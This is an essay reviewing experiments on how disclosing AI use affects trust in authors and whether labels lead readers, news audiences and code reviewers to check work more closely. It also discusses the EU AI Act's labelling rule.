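The lesson of *Nothing to Declare* is harder to apply to AI. People can avoid using AI, just as those advisers could avoid the conflict, so a disclosure rule might persuade some authors to write without it. That would only help oversight if their unaided work had fewer errors. Authors can also use AI without disclosing it, an option the advisers in the dot experiments lacked. Cain warns that people avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule, even when doing so is costly. An author may be able to avoid an AI disclosure rule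 just by describing a rewritten paragraph as a grammar correction.

A rule could instead require authors to certify how many of the cited sources a person opened. Authors could then avoid an embarrassing answer by opening the sources. This is closer to the choice Sah and Loewenstein gave their advisers, who could avoid having anything bad to disclose by doing something that also improved their advice. The researchers guaranteed that every disclosure in those experiments was true, whereas under this rule someone would have to catch authors who lie.

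## Trust in professionals who say they used AI

Experiments have repeatedly found that people think less of professionals who use AI. This could help oversight if distrustful readers check the work more carefully, but it also gives authors a reason to hide how they used AI. For example, an author who describes a rewritten paragraph as a grammar correction may just be protecting their reputation.

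### The loss of trust

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported thirteen experiments in which participants judged a person or organisation that either disclosed using AI for a task or didn't. Those judged included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and, in some experiments, organisations such as investment funds. Disclosure reduced trust in every experiment. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% for graphic designers.

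The grading experiment also compared AI with human help. According to Glessmer's (2025) post about the paper on a teaching blog, students had less trust in a teacher who used AI than in one who used a teaching assistant or one who said nothing about the grading. Delegation alone therefore does not explain the lower trust.

A follow-up experiment gives some idea of how much individual ratings overlap, which a percentage fall in an average doesn't show. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and reading a letter in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. Some, chosen at random, learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (p = 0.03), a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.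 If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 63% chance that a random participant who saw the disclosure would trust the director less than one who didn't.

A dismissal letter may also be an unusually bad place to admit using AI. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticised AI use much more for social tasks than for practical ones, such as writing code or organising schedules.

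### Whether people are worried about errors

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people see the professional's conduct as less proper for the role. People expect professionals to supply their own effort and judgement, and they learn from a disclosure that a machine supplied some of it. In another part of the follow-up, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns, calling the practice unusual, lazy or insincere, and some worried about mistakes. But the researchers had defined three kinds of legitimacy and asked how the acquaintance violated each, so the participants might not have raised all of these objections unprompted.

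Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a person using AI less than an AI working alone. This suggests that people object to something about the person's conduct, because if they trusted AI users less only because they expected more errors, they should trust the person at least as much as the AI. Expected errors still seem to explain part of the loss of trust, since it was smaller, though not absent, among participants who considered AI accurate.

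The researchers also tried gentler wordings, such as saying that AI had only helped with proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not participants already knew AI was involved. A proofreading disclosure gives readers almost no reason to expect factual errors, so readers who trust the work less because of it are not using the disclosure to find those errors.

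Participants trusted authors who disclosed AI use and mentioned human review less than authors who disclosed nothing. In an office where everyone already discloses AI use, however, the relevant comparison is between disclosures that mention human review and disclosures that don't. Mentioning review could still reassure readers too much, even if both kinds of disclosure reduce trust in the author.

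Schilke and Reimann disclose in the 2026 paper that they used ChatGPT to classify the interview answers and copyedit the manuscript, and that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. If their results apply to researchers, this disclosure will have slightly reduced readers' trust in them. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* also concludes that better wording can reduce the stigma but not remove it. It draws on the software company's 2026 experiment with 961 American office workers.

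### Judgements of competence and effort

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025) also describes them in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined completing a task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to consider them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

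The second experiment suggests they were right to worry. Its 1,215 participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than employees who got other help or none. The employee's age, gender and occupation didn't change this. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found a similar penalty in software. Reviewers of identical code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped write it.

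In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer a daily user. The two groups can't both have been right about which candidate would do better, so at least some managers were probably judging candidates by their own habits.

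The penalty also depended on the task. In the last experiment, participants considered AI users less suitable than other candidates for manual tasks such as handwriting notes, but slightly more suitable for sending personalised emails.

These results conflict with Schilke and Reimann's on one point, the effect of frequent AI use. Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less likely to consider other users lazy. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann write that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use reduced the loss of trust, although a positive attitude to technology did. Perhaps frequent users don't think a colleague is lazy for using AI but still hesitate to trust them with something important.

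Reif and colleagues themselves told participants which people had used AI, so their experiments measured reactions to AI use, not to honesty about it. Participants in both sets of experiments also mostly judged people they knew little about. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for a colleague with a long-standing reputation for hard work.

### Paying to punish AI users

Giving someone a low rating costs nothing, but Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend money to act on their disapproval. A group of workers counted emojis in five picture grids, earning 20 pence for each correct answer. Some of them could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. Then 491 people from a representative British sample received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on reducing a worker's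 bonus. Each penny spent removed five pence from the bonus and gained the spender nothing.

The experiment used only workers who had solved all five grids and earned the full £1, so there were no errors to punish. Participants destroyed 9.8% of the bonus, on average, when the worker had no access to AI. When AI was available, the damage depended on how much the worker had used it, or reported using it:

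| Grids solved with AI | Bonus destroyed when AI use was observed | Bonus destroyed when AI use was self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Destroying 36% of a bonus cost participants about seven pence on average. The median loss for the heaviest users was 20%, so some harsh punishers pulled the average up.

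Workers who reported using no AI lost more money than workers whose records showed that they had used none. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that participants suspected some of the denials were false. The difference was statistically significant but was less than two pence. Workers who denied using AI also did not lose significantly more than those who never had access to it. Participants saw denials alongside admissions, which may have made them more suspicious. Workers also had to say whether they had used AI, whereas people who hide AI use in real life can usually avoid mentioning it.

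The disbelief was also much too weak to make admitting AI use more profitable than denying it. A worker who used AI for all five grids lost about 32 pence by admitting it, but would have lost only about 12 pence by denying it.

Niszczota and Grützner think participants were enforcing a norm that rewards should depend on effort. That concern is reasonable when people are paid for effort, but resenting an author for saving time gives a reader no particular reason to look for mistakes.

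### Whether the penalty improves oversight

If AI-assisted work is worse on average, readers who can't judge a particular piece may be right to trust it less. Experiments that hold the work constant don't rule this out, because participants often see only a short description and have to guess at the quality. But lower average quality wouldn't explain why people punish workers with perfect scores, and it would be a poor reason to distrust someone who used AI for proofreading.

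A penalty can even make work worse. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who got better-paid work, and the workers knew the evaluator was supposed to consider only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. Some workers also knew the evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

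Those workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when their use of AI was private. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, so they made about 13% more errors. They spent around 10% longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had strong track records, and telling the workers so, did not help.

The workers' fears were realistic. When Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, their pay depended only on the later accuracy of the person they were paired with. They still marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. In this study the employer revealed the workers' AI use, but a disclosure rule could also discourage people from using a tool that would have made their work more accurate.

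None of these experiments measured whether distrustful people checked work more closely. The closest measure was a question in the warehouse experiment about how comfortable participants would be giving the director a critical task if they could not monitor him. Schilke and Reimann cite earlier research suggesting that people rely more on monitoring when trust falls. This is the best argument that the penalty helps oversight, but wanting to monitor an imaginary director does not show that someone would find an error in his work.

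*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, found that they checked sources more after a one-line AI disclosure but did not report lower trust. If that holds more widely, disclosure may not have to reduce trust to improve oversight.

Readers can suspect AI use even when an author doesn't disclose it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with relevant expertise abstracts of machine-learning papers, some written by humans, some written by a language model and some edited by one. Participants could not reliably tell which were which, but their beliefs about AI's role affected how clear and credible they found an abstract. Participants in a typical trust experiment may not think about AI unless someone mentions it. If readers outside those experiments increasingly suspect AI in everything, disclosure may reduce their trust less, compared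 with silence, than the experiments suggest.

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites an advertising study that found both positive and negative effects of disclosure. It also notes that the experiments it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's, used only American, Dutch and British participants.

### The incentive to hide AI use

Authors who disclose AI use lose trust, which gives them a reason to stay silent. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in an author by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30. An author who cares only about being trusted should stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 18/30, or 60%. Few AI-assisted reports face a risk that high. If disclosure lowered trust by only 3 points,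 the same author should disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above 10%.

The incentive to conceal AI use is stronger for people who depend on their reputation. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that freelancers may be especially motivated to conceal it because client reviews and platform scores affect their future work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers face the most pressure to under-report AI use in the work that matters most to their careers. They may do this without lying outright, for example by deciding that a long early conversation with a model doesn't count because their own revisions replaced what came out of it. If so, editors will get the least reliable disclosures for some of the papers they most need to check.

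In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations could make disclosure voluntary, make it mandatory and enforce it, or try to make AI use normal and accepted. If disclosure is voluntary, people can avoid the loss of trust that comes with it by saying nothing, but readers can't tell whether someone who says nothing used AI. Glessmer considers voluntary disclosure unsuitable for teaching, where students have to say how they used AI and expect the same openness from their teachers.

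In the 2026 paper, Schilke and Reimann warn that if mandatory disclosure isn't strongly enforced, the people who comply will bear the penalty while others avoid it. They suggest AI detectors as one way to enforce it, but Glessmer doubts that detectors are good enough. A false positive could make readers distrust an honest author as much as a real exposure would, and some would not believe the author's denial.

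*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a platform that requires creators to disclose AI use and penalises those it catches hiding it. In the model, some creators may still conceal their use. The platform can prefer a moderate penalty to a severe one, because a severe one would drive away valuable AI-assisted content.

Making AI use normal would reduce the incentive to hide it. Glessmer objects that this assumes AI use is legitimate, which an organisation ought to decide before encouraging people to accept it. Normalising AI use could also weaken oversight. Schilke and Reimann theorise that people first notice that AI use is unusual, which prompts them to evaluate the person more carefully. They expect this reaction to weaken as AI becomes routine, so people who still have doubts may never act on them. Authors might then disclose AI use more honestly, but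 readers might pay less attention. An organisation that wants to normalise AI use would therefore need checks that don't depend on readers being surprised, such as having someone open a sample of the sources in every report.

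## Whether readers of labelled text check it more

Most experiments on AI disclosure record only what people think of a text or its author. A few also record what readers do after seeing a label, such as looking up a source or paying for a fact-check. They mostly use news and other writing for the general public, who have less reason to check it than an editor or a client does.

### Looking up the source of a news article

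In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and colleagues measured both trust and checking among 40 news readers recruited around a research institute. Each participant read twelve short articles over three sessions, half about politics and half about lifestyle topics. ChatGPT had either made small changes to a real news story (the lightly edited versions) or written a new article from one (the largely generated versions).

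Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the other two sessions, one group saw a single line above each article and the other saw a detailed statement. For largely generated articles, the single line was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed statements listed the tasks AI had helped with, said that human journalists or editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

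After each article, participants could spend a token to see which news organisation the story came from and its original headline. They believed their tokens were limited, though they could have checked every article. At the end of each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet that published the articles.

| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
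| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

With the one-line disclosure, readers checked more sources but trusted the articles no less, which is roughly what supporters of disclosure hope for. With the detailed disclosure, they checked slightly more sources still, but trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2, while trust in political articles hardly changed. The overall fall in subscriptions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but the fall to 22% for largely generated articles was significant.

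The increase in checking is less certain than the table suggests because the session without disclosures always came first. People who think their tokens are limited have a reason to save them early and spend them later, and eight participants mentioned spending a token because they had reached the last article. The comparison between the one-line and detailed disclosures avoids this problem, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

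Prajod and colleagues also excluded six of the 40 participants, who said in interviews that they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session. The disclosure was at the top of the article, and participants had instructions to read it. The results therefore apply to people who read disclosures, and the effect on all readers would probably be smaller.

In the interviews, 22 of the remaining 34 participants gave interest or curiosity as a reason for checking a source, 19 mentioned trust, and only four mentioned AI. Lack of interest was also the main reason for not checking. These answers support the idea that people can check more without trusting less, but readers may also not check articles they find dull, whatever the label.

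Readers also didn't clearly focus their checking on the articles where AI had done the most. Prajod and colleagues write that heavy AI involvement often led to more checking, but their averages show this only in some comparisons. Going by those averages, readers with detailed disclosures checked 51% of the lightly edited articles and 40% of the largely generated ones, while readers with one-line disclosures checked 41% and 42%. The groups were too small to rule out a real preference, but readers using the disclosure to decide what to check should have checked the largely generated articles more often.

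Participants who checked an article saw only a logo and a headline. They did not have to compare the article with its source, and the study did not count the errors they found. The study therefore offers some evidence that disclosure leads readers to check more, but none that they catch more mistakes.

### Preferring the disclosure that lowers trust

At the end of the study, the 34 participants saw both kinds of disclosure. Eleven preferred the single line and 22 preferred the detailed version, even though only the detailed version had reduced trust and subscriptions. Those who liked the detail valued knowing which steps involved AI, that a person had approved the article, and where to report errors.

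Prajod and colleagues suggest that the detailed statement may have given readers too much information. A simpler explanation is that it disclosed more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing, while the detailed statement listed structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks. Readers can want this information and still think less of the article because of it.

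The participants were also answering different questions. In the trust questionnaire they judged whether an article was fair, unbiased and accurate, and in the interview they said which statement they would rather see. Neither set of answers shows which statement would help someone find a mistake. Six participants expected readers to skip the detailed version, and some compared it to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. A popular alternative was a short disclosure that readers could click for more detail. This could work well for oversight, because the few readers who intend to check the work could see what AI did, and the others would have only a line to read.

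### Paying for a fact-check

An earlier experiment, which used data from 2023, let readers buy a fact-check. One of its two researchers describes it in a blog post, *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE*. Before judging whether a paragraph was accurate, some participants saw a label showing whether a human or ChatGPT wrote it. Others saw no label and had to guess who wrote it.

Participants who saw labels were more likely to buy a fact-check, but they did not trust human authors more than ChatGPT. They were less confident in their own judgement of the paragraph, whoever had written it. When paragraphs were unlabelled, people tended to trust those they believed a human had written. The researcher concludes that people read differently when they have to think about how a text was produced.

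The labels therefore led readers to check more, but didn't steer those checks towards text labelled as AI-written. Even the words "written by a human" may have reminded readers that a machine could have written the paragraph. The extra checks still have some value. With the invented numbers from the office example, ten additional thorough checks catch 0.7 more errors if they are spread at random and 1.0 more if they all go to AI-assisted reports. But if labels help mainly by reminding people to be careful, a reminder to check, placed on every text, might achieve much the same thing without requiring authors to disclose anything.

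Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that people disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes but responded better to guidance about checking results, which suggests that such a notice should include this guidance. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. These respondents were describing their own habits, mostly with tools they had chosen to use, and people often overstate how carefully they read.

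It is also easier for a participant to buy a fact-check than for a reviewer to check a citation, because the reviewer has to find the paper and understand it.

### Belief, interest and effort

Larger experiments have measured how labels affect readers' opinions, and some of their results are relevant to whether those readers would check the text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page. For half, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT. The sample is unusually good for this kind of research because the survey company recruited people from randomly selected addresses instead of relying on volunteers.

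The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It did not significantly change support for basic income or general concern about online misinformation. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to be larger. This may mean labels will have less effect as people become used to AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

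The label also made people less interested in learning more about the policy. This may weaken oversight if interest is the main reason people look up sources, as it was for Prajod and colleagues' participants. A label could make readers more doubtful about a text and less inclined to spend time on it. An editor who has to read the manuscript may be less affected than someone scrolling through the news.

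Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested whether labels make readers better at telling true claims from false ones. They ran two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. In the first, labelling a headline as AI-generated reduced ratings of its accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for labelling a headline as false. The AI label had this effect on both true and false headlines. If it had led people to examine the claims more carefully, the effect should have been larger for false headlines. However, participants had only a headline, an image and their own knowledge, so even careful readers could have done little to check the claims.

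Labels may not change how people respond to an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The message was about equally persuasive whether it was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled.

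People may also put less effort into a task when AI has already contributed to it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same slogans, but some were told that an AI system had written them and others that a human professional had. At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own, and about a quarter did. Those told that AI had written the originals were 3.4 percentage points, or 13%, less likely to offer one.

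Participants in the slogan experiment wrote slogans rather than checking them, and the difference came mainly from the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people work harder at a follow-up reading task, which is arguably closer to checking. The slogan result still matters for oversight because much checking is also voluntary. A colleague who reads a draft as a favour can stop at any point, and some people may feel that a text no person wrote isn't worth their time.

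### Text without a label

Labelling some texts can also affect how people see unlabelled ones. Research on fact-checking has found an "implied truth effect", in which items without a warning seem more believable once other items have one. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

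Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for a similar effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a control group saw none. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened.

Labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057, about a fifth as much. The increase is an average across real photographs, which it would be sensible to trust more when they carry no label, and unlabelled AI images, which it would be a mistake to trust more. It was clearer for the real photographs and was not significant for the AI images alone, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two.

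The spillover matters more when fewer items carry labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an image by about 0.091, and seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in an unlabelled image by about 0.019. If these effects stayed the same size however few AI images were labelled, labelling fewer than about one in six would increase average belief in AI images (0.019 / (0.019 + 0.091) ≈ 0.17). They probably wouldn't stay exactly the same, since people who rarely see a label have less reason to read anything into its absence.

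*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same kind of spillover in two experiments with 11,044 participants, who judged political news posts. When only some AI-generated images carried labels, people found the unlabelled content more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts that made true claims.

Both studies concerned images, where readers mainly want to know whether an event took place. The effect may differ for professional text, because a report can be wrong whoever wrote it. But readers of text have fewer clues of their own. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that AI alterations had no significant effect on trust when the posts carried no label. It also warns that a model can make a post more credible by adding material that nobody has verified and readers can't trace.

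If the spillover does occur with professional text, voluntary disclosure could lead readers to check unlabelled work less. An editor who sees AI-use statements on a few manuscripts may assume that the others involved no AI, and look less hard for invented references in them than if no manuscript had carried a statement.

### The assurance that a human reviewed it

Readers might also be less careful when a disclosure says that a person reviewed the work. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment suggests why. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw the headlines. The label reduced belief in the headlines when participants saw no definition, or when the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not reduce belief when the definition said that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Altay and Gilardi conclude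 that people distrust labelled headlines because they assume no human supervised the work. An assurance of human review should therefore limit the loss of trust, although Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell.

Prajod and colleagues' results give no sign that the assurance of human review discouraged checking. Readers who saw the detailed disclosures, which included the assurance, checked slightly more sources than readers who saw the single line. But the detailed disclosures also described more AI use and gave an address for reporting errors, and either of these could have increased checking enough to hide a decrease caused by the assurance. A better test would give two groups the same description of AI use, add the sentence about human review for only one group, and count how many planted errors each group finds.

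*Or they could just not use it?* (2023) found that Americans trusted news labelled as AI-generated less, even though they rated it no less accurate or fair. Listing the sources used to generate the article largely removed this loss of trust. Unlike a statement about human review, a list of sources gives readers something to check. But it can reassure readers who never open any of the sources, and the list may contain mistakes.

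### The European Union's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required labels on AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The person or organisation using the AI must disclose this clearly by the time a reader first sees the text. Text that a human has reviewed is exempt.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give two examples of what needs a label: an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and AI-altered reports for investors on a listed company's website. Article 50 doesn't cover a consultant's advice to a client, internal documents or private professional correspondence, so it leaves out much of the work in which offices and clients want AI use disclosed.

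No label is necessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines interpret this to mean that reviewers must know the subject, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting spelling, running an automated review or giving cursory approval is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor signs off. The identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should also be easy for the public to find.

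The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July the European Commission (2026) approved their content but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The EU has delayed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later but left the transparency rules largely untouched, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

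The exemption fits awkwardly with the Commission's stated purpose of helping people make informed decisions by telling them when content came from AI. Under the rule, a newspaper need not label an article that a model wrote in full if an editor has checked it properly. Readers therefore can't tell from a missing label whether AI was involved.

The exemption makes more sense if the label is meant to identify text that nobody has checked. It would then direct readers to the text that most needs their scrutiny. But the label only has to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text, and a reader who has never heard of the exemption won't know that it also implies a lack of adequate review. Some publishers also label articles that they have reviewed, which makes the label a less reliable sign that text is unchecked. The absence of a label doesn't show that anyone checked the text either,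 because the rule doesn't apply to text written without AI.

The rule could still improve oversight even if no reader checks anything. Labels tend to lower trust, so a publisher that wants to avoid one has a reason to check the facts before publication. Similarly, advisers in the experiments turned down a conflict of interest because they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

A publisher could also avoid the label by giving an article a quick read and calling it a review. Readers couldn't tell that article from one that had been properly reviewed, and if labels elsewhere make unlabelled text more credible, they might trust it more than they did before the rule existed. The benefit therefore depends on whether regulators ask for evidence that reviews took place. A more explicit label, stating that AI wrote the text and nobody had checked its facts, would give readers a clearer reason to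 be careful and publishers a stronger reason to check them.

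## Code review with and without an AI label

On most software teams, people check one another's work every day. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it. The colleague can approve the change, comment on particular lines or ask for corrections. Unlike most people reading the news, code reviewers are supposed to look for mistakes, whether or not anyone has disclosed using AI. Code also suits experiments, because researchers can plant bugs in known places and show reviewers the same change under different labels.

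Many open-source projects now ask contributors to disclose AI use. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found that 60 of 118 project policies on AI required disclosure to help maintainers verify AI-generated content. A few projects explicitly don't require it, and one compares AI to a keyboard. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) found that 48.8% of policies required disclosure and 46.6% gave no explicit guidance on it. Some rules apply only to "significant" or "substantial" use, and contributors can interpret those words as they like. Projects also disagree about whether the disclosure belongs in the pull request description or in the commit message, a note kept in the program's permanent history.

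### Ratings of identical code

In an experiment with 1,026 engineers, Acar and colleagues found that people who wrote code with AI were rated 9% less competent than people who wrote identical code without it. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. According to LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025), it was 6% for men and 13% for women. Men who did not use AI rated women who did 26% lower. Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, also reports the experiment in a paper with two of the others.

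The engineers worked for a large Chinese technology company where only 41% had adopted AI tools. According to a summary in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who had not adopted AI rated the author 0.46 standard deviations lower when told the author had used AI, while adopters rated the author only 0.02 lower.

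Two arguments might justify some penalty, but neither explains why it was twice as large for women, or why the people who knew the tools best applied almost none. Tamay Besiroglu, chief executive of Mechanize, told LeadDev that engineers who use AI are less likely to fully understand their code. Good code is also weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if AI helped to write it.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that the research team seemed to assume adopting AI was good. Engineers might have legitimate reservations, such as a fear of rare but serious mistakes. The researchers suggested that managers could remove the "AI-assisted" label. This would protect authors from the penalty, but reviewers would lose any help the label gave them.

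Butler and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Microsoft in late 2025, in which 447 software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The supposed authors had gender-neutral names and were either entry-level engineers or principal engineers, a much more senior grade. Each commit message ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The researchers randomly varied which author and which sentence accompanied each piece.

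The sentence disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. The estimated penalty on the competence scale was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a penalty of 0.13 to a bonus of 0.06. The penalty found at the Chinese company would be about 0.28 on the same scale, so the Microsoft result rules out a penalty that large for this kind of disclosure.

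Butler and colleagues think the penalty was absent because AI use is normal at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. The Chinese results allow a rough check. If adopters apply a penalty of 0.02 and everyone else applies 0.46, the average penalty at Microsoft should be 0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46 ≈ 0.03, which matches the Microsoft estimate. But this counts occasional users as adopters. If only the 55% who used AI often or always count, the expected penalty is 0.553 × 0.02 + 0.447 × 0.46 ≈ 0.22, larger than the Microsoft results allow. Either occasional use is enough to remove the penalty, or something else about the company or the experiment also reduced it.

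Many participants may have overlooked the sentence. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had noticed it. Among reviews with optional written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the sentence disclosed AI use, compared with 7 of 236 when it denied AI use. Some participants therefore noticed the sentence, but the total number is unknown.

Job titles did affect ratings. When the author was described as entry-level rather than as a principal engineer, participants rated the author 0.18 standard deviations less competent and the same code 0.15 lower. The study may exaggerate how much more job titles matter than AI use, because the title stayed on screen in a header, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in the commit message.

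Reviewers thought less of the junior engineers' code but did not comment on it more, which is further evidence that a lower opinion of work doesn't necessarily lead to more scrutiny. The number of comments is a rough measure, because a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say, or leave five comments about spacing. Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one comment partway through the study because some participants had left none, even on code with planted bugs.

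The experiment also compared a statement that AI had been used with a statement that it hadn't, so all the reviewers read something about AI. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, labels naming either a human or ChatGPT as the author led people to check more. If both statements in the Microsoft experiment made reviewers more careful by the same amount, the experiment would have found no difference between them. It therefore can't show what would happen if a team that currently says nothing about AI began disclosing its use.

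### Where reviewers look

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI. About 61% said they needed more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 19.4% said they would block a human-written change and 43.9% an AI-written one. These answers are self-reported, and they concern code written mainly by AI, whereas most disclosures claim less AI involvement than that.

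In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to measure what reviewers did. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 European organisations and gave them four Python files to review, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. They asked participants to imagine working at a company that allowed AI-generated code as long as the author labelled it.

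The code came from pre-ChatGPT versions of two popular open-source projects, so people had written all of it, apart from changes the researchers made for the experiment. In two of the four files, Khojah and colleagues marked one or two passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. The label highlighted the passage and gave the time of generation and the prompt a programmer had supposedly typed. Some participants saw each of the seven passages with a label and others saw it without one, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

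The first measure was how long participants' eyes rested on a passage, counting only pauses of more than a fifth of a second. Participants looked at labelled passages for an estimated 39% longer, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from about 9% to 75%. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56.

The label's effect varied by passage. One complicated six-line passage took about 15 seconds without the label, and the label added about 5 seconds, or 33%. For a 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made almost no difference for very short passages. The estimates for individual passages are much less certain than the overall result, so 60% may not be typical of complex code.

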